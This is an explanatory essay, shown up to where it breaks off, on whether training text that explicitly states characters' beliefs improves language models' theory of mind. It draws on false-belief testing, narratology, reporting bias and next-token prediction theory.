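# Does training text that states mental states explicitly improve language models' theory of mind?

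## Theory of mind, stated mental states and the question

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists later tested it in children and adults, and more recently researchers have tested it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns by predicting text, much of which is about people. Writers sometimes state what those people think and sometimes leave readers to infer it.

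Explicit mental-state text names a mental state and usually gives its content. Implicit mental-state text gives only actions, speech or perceptions and leaves the reader to work out the mental state. For example, Anna puts her keys in the drawer and goes for a run, and Ben moves them to a hook by the door while she is out. A story can state her false belief explicitly: "Anna comes home. She thinks the keys are in the drawer." It can also imply the same belief: "Anna comes home, opens the drawer and stands there looking into it." Most fiction mixes the two, and many passages fall somewhere in between.

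Either text that states mental states or text that describes only behaviour could teach a language model more about minds. When a text states a character's belief close to the events that produced it, a model can learn how beliefs relate to events. If the text gives only her behaviour, a model may only be able to predict what she does next by keeping track of what she saw.

### The false belief task

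Any answer needs a way to measure theory of mind, and ordinary predictions of behaviour are a poor one. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, point out that someone who knows the chocolate is in the basket can predict that a hungry person will look there from the chocolate's location alone, without considering that person's mind. A useful test needs a case where the person's belief is false.

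Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a false belief task in 1983. In their story, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. A child who points to the green cupboard is answering with where the chocolate is, not where Maxi thinks it is. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. The best-known version of the task uses two dolls named Sally and Anne.

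In the true belief control, Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer changes to the green cupboard. This control matters more for language models than for small children, because a model may have learned from the many retellings of the famous Sally-Anne story that the answer is always the place where the object started. Such a model would score 100% on false belief items alone, but only 50%, the same as guessing, on a test with an equal number of true belief controls. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue for scoring both, and found a milder form of this imbalance in 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). As model size increased, accuracy on false beliefs rose and accuracy on true beliefs fell. Adults also do slightly worse on the true belief versions, so a gap does not by itself show that a model is relying on a shortcut,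 but the gap in models was far larger.

Several of the 2026 experiments use the same 192 passages, which Sean Trott and coworkers wrote for a 2023 study. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) describes 12 scenarios, each with 16 versions. The versions vary whether the main character sees the object being moved, which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, so that a rule such as "pick the most recent location" scores 50%. They also vary the knowledge cue, which is whether the final sentence names the belief ("John thinks the book is in the...") or only an action ("John looks for the book in the..."). This wording affects the answers of both models and people. The explicitness varied here is in the test question and is separate from explicitness in the training text.

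### How models learn, and how to test one that cannot take instructions

At each point in a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability another time. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over a huge corpus. Nobody labels the text for grammar or for what the characters believe, so any skill with either is a by-product of learning to predict tokens. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) calls such skills "by-catch".

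The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Developers then apply post-training, which uses examples of instructions with good answers, people's rankings of competing answers, or rewards for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. The last method produces reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Fine-tuning means any further training on a chosen dataset.

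Base models matter here because they show what the corpus alone has taught, before anyone rewards the model for being helpful. But they follow questions badly. When van Dijk and coworkers compared 11 models with children in 2023, they had to turn the questions for base models into unfinished sentences, because such models continue a prompt and do not follow its instructions. A cleaner method ignores what the model writes and looks at the probabilities. The tester supplies the Maxi story, ends it with "Maxi looks for the chocolate in the", and compares the probability of "blue" (the start location) with that of "green" (the end location):

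log-odds = log p(Start) − log p(End)

Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.30 and "green" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over words the measure ignores. The log-odds are ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.10. A positive value favours the start location, which is correct for a false belief. If Maxi instead stays in the kitchen and the probabilities become 0.24 and 0.16, the log-odds fall to about 0.41. The value is still positive, which is wrong for a true belief, but the drop shows that the model responded to Maxi's presence.

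Accuracy and sensitivity can therefore differ, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the 192 passages through 41 open-weight models. In 14 of the models, the log-odds shifted reliably in the right direction with what the character had seen. Average accuracy was only 56.4%. The best models reached 74.5%, and people reached 82.7%.

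### Where models stand in late 2026

Much larger models now answer the classic stories almost perfectly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 got every Sally-Anne question right, including second-order questions about what one character thinks another believes. They also came close to full marks on the Strange Stories, short tales of white lies, sarcasm and double bluff in which the reader has to explain why a character said something.

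Deeper nesting still causes trouble. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, tested four recent models in October 2026 on an older benchmark, Hi-ToM, and on a new one, HopToM, whose questions run from first order ("Where does Amy think the cake is?") to fifth. These are the percentages correct when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | HopToM, first order | HopToM, fourth order | Hi-ToM, all orders |
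|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 42 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 49 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 43 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76 | 23 | 62.5 |

Extended thinking, a setting that lets a model work for much longer, raised the fourth-order average to 60.5%. These results don't show that the models do worse than people, because human participants in a small pilot got about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions right, although they could not reread the stories when answering.

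Models have more trouble with a test that looks much easier. In one story from *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the dog finds a badly injured person deep in the brush, out of Mark's sight. The model must predict whether Mark will look for his dog or call an ambulance. On 500 such questions, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.4 scored 61% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%. Two people who answered 50 questions each averaged 92%. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on short, rule-generated stories about the location of objects. Yang and colleagues think the usual question format helps models, because a question like "What does Sally think is in the box?" already cues them to track what Sally knows. Questions about what Mark will do next contain no such cue, and scores rose when the prompt supplied one.

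The experiments that bear on training text mostly use far smaller models than these. The largest model that Trott and colleagues describe in their main sample has 32 billion parameters, and the best performer has 13 billion. Researchers have good reason to choose such models, because they cannot study the effect of a corpus without knowing what is in it, and most companies with closed models do not disclose even a model's size or how much text it was trained on. But accuracy in that sample rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in parameters, so an effect of training text in a small model could shrink, grow or vanish in a large one.

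### What a high score shows

Researchers who look at the same scores disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to an ambiguity in the word "have". It can mean that a model gives the answers people give, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with a program that looks up products in a stored table, which gives the same answers as a person who multiplies but has not learned the procedure. They also compare it with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its forehead when it sees its reflection. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot would also pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself.

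On this reading, most of the positive findings concern whether models give the same answers as people, and most of the negative ones concern whether they compute those answers the same way, so both can be right. The second standard is stricter but hard to apply, because psychologists have not settled how people infer mental states. Some think people hold a theory of how minds produce actions and use it to reason from actions back to mental states. Others think people simulate the situation with their own decision-making, or infer mental states more directly from visible features.

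Evidence also shows that some tests are weak. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) surveyed 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind datasets. Fewer than half had checked for patterns that a machine could exploit and a human would overlook. Every study that found models outperforming people had skipped this check. Soubki and Rambow then fine-tuned three small, old models, none above about 250 million parameters, on four of the datasets. The models scored between 93% and 100% on SimpleToM and BigToM, where published scores were very high, and between 49% and 66% on FANToM and Common-ToM, where models had done worse.

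A small model can find a shortcut after training on a dataset, but this does not prove that a large model used the same shortcut when it answered the questions without that training. Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that the high-scoring datasets may just be easier. In either case, a high score on them is weak evidence of deep theory of mind.

The structure of a question can also allow shortcuts. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched the cake's last move, and each knows the others watched, the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is wherever the cake is. You et al. went through the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM and found that only three needed a separate event for each layer of belief. In 85% of the questions, the correct answer matched the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location. They also examined a handwritten benchmark,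 MoToMQA. It has 21 true statements with at least three layers of mental states, and for 10 of these the story explicitly states the nested mental state, so a model can get them right by reading. This is a problem for studying stated beliefs, because a test that states the belief cannot show whether a model could have inferred it.

Reasoning models also have this problem. de Haan and colleagues wrote altered versions of the classic tasks, and every model they tried scored zero on both versions of one story about a flower that changes place while its owner is at school. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, but the correct answer depended on picturing the room.

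### Three questions in one

Whether stated mental states improve theory of mind is really three questions, and they could have different answers.

An experimenter can test whether text about minds improves theory of mind by removing such text from a training corpus, or adding more of it, and comparing the resulting models. A drop or gain in performance would show that the text matters. It would not show which sentences caused the change, because a novel that states what its characters believe also shows them acting on their beliefs.

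Testing whether stating beliefs helps more than implying them requires two corpora that describe the same events and differ only in whether they include sentences about belief. No published experiment appears to have done this for pretraining. Indirect evidence comes from studies of children, rewritten corpora that also change other things, and fine-tuning on stories that state the characters' beliefs. Each is somewhat informative, but none settles the question.

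A further question is whether any gain carries over to new situations. Fine-tuning brought Soubki and Rambow's small models close to perfect scores on stories like those they were trained on. A model trained on stories full of stated beliefs could likewise improve on similar stories and still predict that Mark will call an ambulance for someone he has never seen.

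## How stories convey what characters think

Scholars in narratology, the study of how narratives work, have spent decades classifying the ways writers convey thoughts. Their distinctions show that "explicit" covers several features of a text, and that a sentence can have one without the others. This makes it harder to define a corpus full of stated beliefs.

### One scene in four versions

A novelist could write Anna's return from her run, after Ben has moved her keys to the hook, in at least four ways:

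- Behaviour only: "Anna came in from her run, walked past the hook and opened the drawer."
- Free indirect discourse: "Anna came in from her run. She was late again, but at least the keys were here in the drawer, where she had left them this morning."
- Quoted thought: "Anna came in from her run. 'I'm late again,' she thought, 'but at least the keys are here in the drawer, where I left them this morning.'"
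- Narrator's report: "Anna came in from her run. She thought the keys were still in the drawer and did not know that Ben had moved them."

| Version | What the words state | What the reader must infer | Whose viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Anna's movements | That she wants the keys and thinks they are in the drawer | An outside observer's |
| Free indirect discourse | That the keys are in the drawer | That this is Anna's thought, and that it is false | Anna's, in the narrator's tense and person |
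| Quoted thought | That Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer | That she is wrong | Anna's |
| Narrator's report | Anna's belief, and that she does not know about the move | Her mood, and any words in her head | The narrator's |

The last three versions follow Dorrit Cohn's *Transparent Minds* (1978), which describes three modes of presenting thought in third-person fiction. In the narrator's report (Cohn's "psycho-narration"), the narrator describes a character's mind in the narrator's own words. This mode can cover feelings the character never puts into words, or sum up months of changing opinion in a sentence. Quoted thought gives the character's words as if they were speech. Free indirect discourse (Cohn's "narrated monologue") keeps the character's wording but uses the narrator's tense and person. Cohn tests for it by changing the tense and person to see whether the result is quoted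 thought. The example here passes, because "she was late" becomes "I'm late".

Free indirect discourse is hard to classify when sorting training text, because it gives the full content of a character's belief without saying that it is a belief. Anna's keys are on the hook, so the sentence that places them in the drawer is false if taken literally. A model that treated that sentence as the narrator's would give too little probability to a continuation in which Anna finds the drawer empty.

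Ann Banfield's *Unspeakable Sentences* (1982) explains how grammar can signal that such a sentence belongs to a character. Words like "here" and "this morning" normally refer to the speaker's own place and time. In Anna's version they appear with the past tense "were" and refer to her kitchen and her morning. Exclamations and direct questions can also signal a character's thoughts. "Where were the wretched things?" can be Anna's thought, but it is ungrammatical after "she thought that". Banfield argued that these sentences express a character's consciousness and have no speaker. Others, such as Roy Pascal in *The Dual Voice* (1977), hear both the narrator and the character, which would explain how a novelist can quote a character's thoughts and mock them at once. A corpus study can use software to search for these grammatical signs, but it would miss many cases, such as "She was late again",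 which contains none of them.

In 1972, Gérard Genette distinguished who speaks in a story from who perceives, and called the latter focalization. With zero focalization, the narrator tells more than any character knows, as in the report about Anna and Ben. Internal focalization limits the story to what one character knows, and external focalization limits it to what an observer could see and hear. This affects whether a story can teach anything about false beliefs. If a novel stays strictly inside Anna's head, readers share her mistake until she learns about the hook. The text contrasts her belief with the facts only when readers know more than she does. Two corpora could contain "thinks" equally often but differ greatly in how often they contrast a character's belief with the facts.

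### Minds in action and by implication

In *Fictional Minds* (2004), Alan Palmer argued that narratologists had paid too much attention to inner speech, the words that run through a character's head. People never put most of their intentions, moods and beliefs into words, and Palmer argued that novels present these largely by describing what characters do. He saw thought and action as a continuum. For example, "Ben hid the keys" describes both a movement and an intention to keep someone from finding them. Cohn had already recognized that narrators can report wordless states, so the two disagree partly about emphasis, but Palmer extended the study of fictional minds to sentences that look like plain accounts of action.

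Van Dijk's thesis gives an example from a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometrical shapes. One viewer described a small triangle and a circle as lovers and said the large triangle "spies the young love". Someone who spies is watching and wants to stay unnoticed, so a single action verb conveys both a perception and a desire.

If Palmer is right, a corpus filter that only detects verbs such as "think" will miss most of the text about minds. Suppose a researcher used the filter to remove every sentence with such a verb, trained a model on the rest and found that its theory of mind was no worse. The result would show that the model doesn't need those verbs, but it would provide little evidence about whether the model needs text about minds, since characters would still hide, spy and pretend throughout the corpus.

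Lisa Zunshine argues in *The Secret Life of Fiction* (2015) that reading fiction uses the same theory of mind as daily life but demands much more of it. *The Secret Life of Literature* (2022) illustrates this with the scene in *Tom Sawyer* where Tom pretends to enjoy the chore of whitewashing a fence until his friends pay to take over. To follow the joke, a reader needs to grasp something like "Tom doesn't want his friends to realise that he hates the work", which nests one mental state inside another inside a third. Zunshine argues that most such nested states in literature are implied, and that some texts spell out almost none. She supports this with many examples, from *Gilgamesh* to Sally Rooney, but does not count how often the states are implied.

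On Zunshine's view, a filter that counts "think" would also rank texts wrongly, because a novel that requires constant mind-reading could score near zero. The filter can miss mental states that an author spells out. Mark Twain writes that Tom Sawyer, while showing off outside Becky Thatcher's house, takes comfort in "the hope that she had been near some window" and noticed him. This names Tom's mental state, but with a noun rather than a verb. Searching for embedded clauses instead of verbs would pick up sentences that contain nobody's perspective, such as "The rat that the cat chased is grey," an example from Whalen and colleagues (2016).

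Zunshine adds that fiction that states its characters' nested thoughts explicitly is more likely to be considered popular than literary. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026), a study of what novels contribute to the language model BERT, describes BookCorpus, a widely used training collection, as seven thousand novels typical of the commercial fiction of the early 2010s. BookCorpus may therefore state such thoughts more often than novels assigned in college courses do, but this is a guess, and checking it would require a count.

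It is less clear how far Zunshine's argument applies to models. She places nested mental states in the experience of reading rather than in the text itself, and accepts that different readers construct them differently. So the claim that fiction is full of implied minds is partly about how practised readers interpret it. A language model trained on *Tom Sawyer* gets the same words as those readers, but it may not construct the same mental states from them.

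### How often text names mental states

Counts of mental-state words show how often a text mentions mental states explicitly, but they miss states that are only implied. Dyer, Shatz and Wellman (2000), in *Young children's storybooks as a source of mental state information*, analysed 90 books, half for three- to four-year-olds and half for five- to six-year-olds. In both groups, the text referred to a mental state about once every three sentences, and roughly every second reference was of a new type. The pictures seldom conveyed these states without the words. In more than a third of the books, pictures and text together created irony, for example when the reader could see something that a character could not.

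The rate depends heavily on what counts as a reference to a mental state. *Reading Minds*, an analysis of the most-borrowed children's books in six Indiana libraries, used software to search for words such as "think", "feel" and "know". In preliminary results from 438 books, it found an average of 1.68 such words per book. At the rate in the older study, a book of 60 sentences would contain about 20 references. The books may have differed too, but a gap this large suggests that a short word list misses many references.

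Piper and Zhou (2024), in *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, studied which kinds of words distinguish adult fiction from non-fiction. They sorted words into 40 classes, such as cognition verbs ("know", "think") and body nouns ("eyes", "hand"), and trained a classifier to separate 1,934 works of fiction from 627 of non-fiction by how often each class occurred. It reached an F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, of 0.973 out of 1. The classes that most strongly indicated fiction were perception verbs, body nouns and verbs of physical contact. Cognition verbs were not in the top five in any of the comparisons, which also covered fan fiction, folk tales and English-language fiction from India, Nigeria and South Africa.

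Piper's earlier work with different word categories gave a similar result. Piper's lecture slides *Fiction's Functions* describe a decision tree that separates contemporary third-person novels from histories, starting with whether words of perception make up more than about 2.4% of the text. Only one of the 173 texts at or below that level was a novel. Piper concluded that an account of what fiction does should go "beyond theories of mind" and start from a person's sensory encounter with the world. *The Social Lives of Literary Characters* (Piper and colleagues, 2024) used 13,395 manual annotations and found that fiction also favours more physical interactions between characters.

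This fits Palmer's view that fictional minds appear largely in action. Novels may still name thoughts often, because a classifier picks out only differences, and non-fiction may use "think" and "believe" just as freely. Verbs such as "know", "think", "remember" and "believe" did distinguish novels from epics, fairy tales and other kinds of fiction in a 2016 article by Piper, which the blog post *Fictionality as an intelligible and stable category of discourse* (2017) quotes at length.

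Piper and Zhou's classifier recognised all 100 simple stories by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as fiction when it was trained on folk tales, but only about two-thirds when it was trained on contemporary books. Machine-written training stories that resemble folk tales may name thoughts less often than novels do.

The prominence of perception words matters for theory of mind because what characters see and hear affects what they believe. Whether Anna saw Ben move the keys, for example, determines where she thinks they are. A text that often describes what characters see and hear therefore gives a reader, or possibly a model, much of the evidence needed to infer unstated beliefs.

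### Why stated beliefs are a skewed sample

Writers do not mention things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* and illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time".

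Gordon and Van Durme's explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers leave out what readers will assume anyway and favour what is interesting. Gordon and Van Durme include "people do and say things for reasons" among the things writers seldom state, and this idea is close to the core of theory of mind.

They did not count beliefs, but their account implies that a belief is worth stating mainly when it is false, doubtful or in dispute. If Anna opens a drawer to get her keys, readers can infer that she believes they are in it, so the writer doesn't need to say so. Suppose the characters in a set of stories hold 1,000 beliefs about where things are, of which 50 are false. If writers state 40% of the false beliefs and 2% of the true ones, they will state 20 false beliefs and 19 true ones. Just over half of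 the stated beliefs are then false, compared with 5% of all the beliefs. A model that learned about belief only from such sentences could come to treat "thinks" as a sign that someone is wrong.

Stated beliefs over-represent error because they leave out the ordinary cases, in which characters go to where they rightly think things are. Descriptions of behaviour include many of these cases. But when a belief is true, a model can predict the action from the facts alone, as Bloom and German noted about people, so it has little need to represent beliefs for most behaviour. The most informative passages may be those in which a character acts on a mistake, whether or not the narrator mentions the mistake.

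Writers' phrasing can reveal knowledge they leave unstated. Gordon and Van Durme use the sentence "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" to infer that dropped glasses often break, because "but" signals a failed expectation. Similarly, "Anna opened the drawer, but the keys were gone" implies that she believed the keys were there.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can recover of the mental states that text leaves implicit. Maarten Sap and coworkers, cited by van Dijk, doubt that books, newspapers and Wikipedia contain enough information about mental states, because so much of it stays implicit. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models partly make up for what writers leave out. The models were better at judging the plausibility of common things that people rarely mention, but they overestimated the plausibility of very rare things.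 The study covered actions, outcomes and properties, so its findings are only suggestive about beliefs.

### A coding scheme for explicitness

Anyone who wants to compare corpora, or rewrite one, needs a measure that keeps these differences apart. A workable scheme takes each belief, desire or intention that a passage conveys and asks four yes-or-no questions:

- State named: does a word such as "thinks", "hope" or "sure" name the mental state? Fillers such as "you know" don't count.
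- Content given: do the words give what the person believes or wants?
- Holder identified: does the text attribute the state to a particular person or group?
- Contrast with reality marked: does the same sentence or the next one point out that the content differs from the facts?

| Passage | State named | Content given | Holder identified | Contrast marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | No | No | No | No |
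| Free indirect discourse | No | Yes | No | No |
| Quoted thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrator's report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Anna thought about the keys." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "There was a suspicion that the keys had gone." | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Research on children gives a reason to record contrast separately. In *Mind what mother says* (2007), mothers made up stories for wordless picture books. Their children's theory-of-mind scores correlated with how much the mothers explained thoughts, gave causes for them or contrasted them, but not with how often they simply mentioned thinking. The study was small and correlational, so it cannot show that the contrasts helped.

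Coders would also need a rule for verbs such as "hide" and "spy", which imply a mental state without naming one. These verbs get a "no" for the first question and a separate tag. One sentence can also convey two states with different codes. "Anna was surprised to find the drawer empty" names her surprise but only implies her earlier belief. Two people should code a sample independently, because readers will disagree about which sentences are free indirect discourse.

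The four answers should not be combined into a single score. Free indirect discourse gives only the content of a belief. "Anna thought about the keys" names the state and its holder but gives neither the content nor the contrast. Separate codes also let an experimenter change a few features and hold the rest fixed. For example, adding "she thought" to the free indirect version names the state and its holder, and adding "but Ben had moved them" to the quoted sentence changes only the contrast.

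## What a language model can learn from a stated belief

A language model learns by predicting the next word. Adding a stated belief to a story changes both what the model has to predict and what it can use to make its predictions, so it could change what the model learns.

### The training signal with and without the statement

Call the events of a story c, a sentence about a mental state m, and the behaviour that follows b. In Anna's story, c ends with Ben moving her keys from the drawer to the hook during her run. The sentence m is "She thinks the keys are in the drawer", and b is "She opens the drawer". Training raises the log-probability of the text, and the log-probabilities of successive parts add up. If the story contains all three parts in this order, then after the events the model trains on

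log p(m | c) + log p(b | c, m)

where the bar means "given". The first term rewards the model for predicting Anna's belief from what happened. The second rewards it for predicting her action from the events and her belief. So the statement is first a target, which the model must infer, and then an input, which it can use.

If the writer leaves the statement out, training fits only log p(b | c). Anna still believes something, and a model that took this into account would add up the possibilities:

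p(b | c) = Σ p(m | c) × p(b | c, m)

The sum covers every belief m that Anna might hold. Suppose a model early in training gives a high probability to people knowing where things are. It assigns 0.1 to Anna believing that the keys are in the drawer and 0.9 to her believing that they are on the hook. It has already learned that people usually look where they think things are, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her opening the drawer in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With these invented numbers, p(b | c) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

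In the story, Anna then opens the drawer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she believes the keys are there rises from 0.1 to 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Training on her action moves the model's guess towards 0.5, which only partly corrects the mistake, whereas a stated belief would move it towards 1. If Anna puts the kettle on instead, which is equally likely under both beliefs, the probability stays at 0.1 and the model learns nothing about her belief. The model also learns nothing about her belief from her opening the drawer if it has not yet learned that people look where they think things are.

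The sum describes a model that represents beliefs, but next-word training doesn't require a model to do so. A network could predict Anna's action with a rule such as "people look for something where they last put it". This rule works here but fails if Ben phones Anna during her run and tells her about the hook.

### Where the statement comes

The order of the sentences determines which inferences the model has to make.

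| Order | What the model predicts the belief from | What the model predicts the behaviour from |
|---|---|---|
| Events, belief, behaviour | The events | The events and the stated belief |
| Belief, events, behaviour | Whatever came before the scene | The stated belief and the events |
| Events, behaviour, belief | The events and the behaviour | The events alone |

In the second order, a story might begin "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" and only then describe how they got there and how Ben moved them. The model has to predict the belief before it has any evidence for it, and doesn't need to infer it afterward because the text has already stated it. It therefore gets no practice at inferring beliefs from events. It does get some practice at predicting events from beliefs, since this opening suggests that someone is about to move the keys.

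In the third order, the model must predict Anna's action before it reads the belief that explains it. It can then complete "She thought the keys were in the" by copying "drawer" from the earlier statement that she opened it. Only the first order requires the model to predict the belief from the events alone, but the stated belief then makes her action easy to predict.

### The case for stating beliefs

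Text without stated beliefs can still teach a model about minds. Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writers as people with beliefs and desires who form an intention to communicate and then produce text. A corpus contains only the text, so training fits the text's total probability over all the mental states that could have produced it, as in the sum above. Andreas argues that models still sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and the people in it, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

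A toy experiment shows how this could work. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten statements by one of three types of author. One type believed the statements in set A, another believed those in set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. The documents did not state the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on them. A simple classifier could then read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for A-type documents, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

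Andreas also discusses a model that Alec Radford and coworkers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its neurons came to track whether a review was positive and predicted the ratings with 92% accuracy.

Both examples are favourable cases because the hidden state affects nearly everything in the document. An author of type A reveals the type in statement after statement, but Anna's mistake about her keys may affect only one action in a whole chapter. The hidden states in these examples also belong to the author, whereas a false belief in a story belongs to a character, and the author usually knows it is false.

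Stated beliefs could help most where this indirect evidence is limited. Andreas notes that models learning hidden variables without labels often infer the wrong values. In grammar induction, where a program tries to discover sentence structure from raw text, a few dozen annotated examples greatly improve results. Andreas suggests, but does not show, that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might also improve language models. Fiction already contains something similar in its statements of what characters believe and want. If labels help here as they do in grammar induction, a model might need only a modest number of stated beliefs to learn to infer unstated ones in the rest of its corpus.

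Some statements may be more useful than others. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger). For simple maths problems, they almost never contained the answer but often demonstrated the method, for example with code for calculating a slope. The same document tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same kind.

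If beliefs work the same way, which the study did not test, a model would learn more from "Anna had not seen Ben move the keys, so she thought they were in the drawer" than from "Anna thought the keys were in the drawer." The first sentence shows how to infer what someone believes from what they saw.

### The case against: a shortcut

Once a story has said that Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer, a model can copy the word "drawer" to predict where she will look, without keeping track of who was in the room. A corpus that always stated beliefs would give a model little practice at predicting behaviour from events alone, which it must do when a text leaves beliefs unstated.

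Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated a similar failure with a puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with several paths leading out from its centre, and must write out the path that ends at a given goal. The puzzle is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal. But during training, the model predicts each step given all the correct earlier steps, so after the first step it only needs to look up the one connection that leads onward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

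Only the first step requires finding the whole path, and the later steps no longer train the network to do that. Two types of network failed completely on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. Training them to predict several steps at once, without showing them the earlier ones, fixed the problem in some settings.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes this shortcut to too much supervision. Most of the words the model trains on support the simple lookup, and only one supports the task the experimenters wanted it to learn. The paper also shows that changing the task's setup can prevent the shortcut.

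The problem is milder for stated beliefs than for the star puzzle. In the puzzle, the model gets little useful training on the hard step. In a story that describes the events first, the hard step is predicting the belief, and the statement trains the model to do that. The statement makes only the action easy to predict. Real corpora also contain many scenes without a stated belief, where the model still has to predict behaviour from events.

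A model trained only on stories with stated beliefs could still have a weakness. It would have learned to infer beliefs from events and actions from beliefs, but always with the belief written down in between. If a test ends "Anna opens the" without stating her belief, the model would have to do both steps silently, which its training would not have required. It might then do better when it can write out the belief before answering.

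### When writers state only some beliefs

Stated beliefs are also imperfect labels because the first term, log p(m | c), measures how likely a writer is to write the sentence, which depends on more than how likely Anna is to hold the belief. If reporting bias leads writers to mention false beliefs more readily than true ones, the word "thinks" is a clue that the belief is false.

An invented example shows how strong the clue could be. Of 100 scenes, 80 involve a true belief and 20 a false one. Writers use "thinks" in 5% of the true-belief scenes and 60% of the false-belief scenes.

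| | True belief | False belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with "thinks" | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Scenes without "thinks" | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| All scenes | 80 | 20 | 100 |

False beliefs occur in 20% of all scenes in the corpus, but in 75% (12 of 16) of the scenes that use "thinks". A model that learned to associate the word with false beliefs would therefore be right about this corpus.

In a true belief control for this model, Anna watches Ben move the keys, and the text ends with "Anna thinks the keys are on the". If the model treats her watching as evidence of 10 to 1 for a true belief, the odds of a false belief become 3 to 10, a probability of about 23%, and the model answers correctly. If it gives her watching a weight of only 2 to 1, the odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%, and it answers incorrectly. The break-even weight is 3 to 1.

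Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether the belief is true. Among scenes with true beliefs, writers would have to use "thinks" equally often whether or not the text shows the character watching, and the same would have to hold for scenes with false beliefs. But real writers might avoid "thinks" when a character has just watched something happen, and use "knows" instead.

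With the same numbers, the model makes the opposite mistake when "thinks" is absent, because only 8 of the 84 remaining scenes involve a false belief. If Anna misses the move and the model weights that evidence 2 to 1, the odds of a false belief are 16 to 76, so the model wrongly predicts that she will go to the hook. With a weight of 10 to 1, the odds are 80 to 76, which barely favor a false belief, and the model gets the answer right.

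A model that gives too little weight to what characters see would therefore fail true belief questions that contain "thinks" and false belief questions that don't. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured this pattern in open models. Such a model might have learned a lot from stated beliefs and still do badly on a balanced test, where "thinks" appears equally often with true and false beliefs and so doesn't help distinguish them.

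If an annotator instead added a statement of belief to all 100 scenes, 80 of the statements would describe true beliefs and 20 would describe false ones. The odds that a belief is false would then stay at 1 to 4 when the belief word appears.

### Training on thoughts that nobody wrote down

Researchers have tried similar annotation, mostly for reasoning in general. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a web document as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write out the missing background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages and thoughts together.

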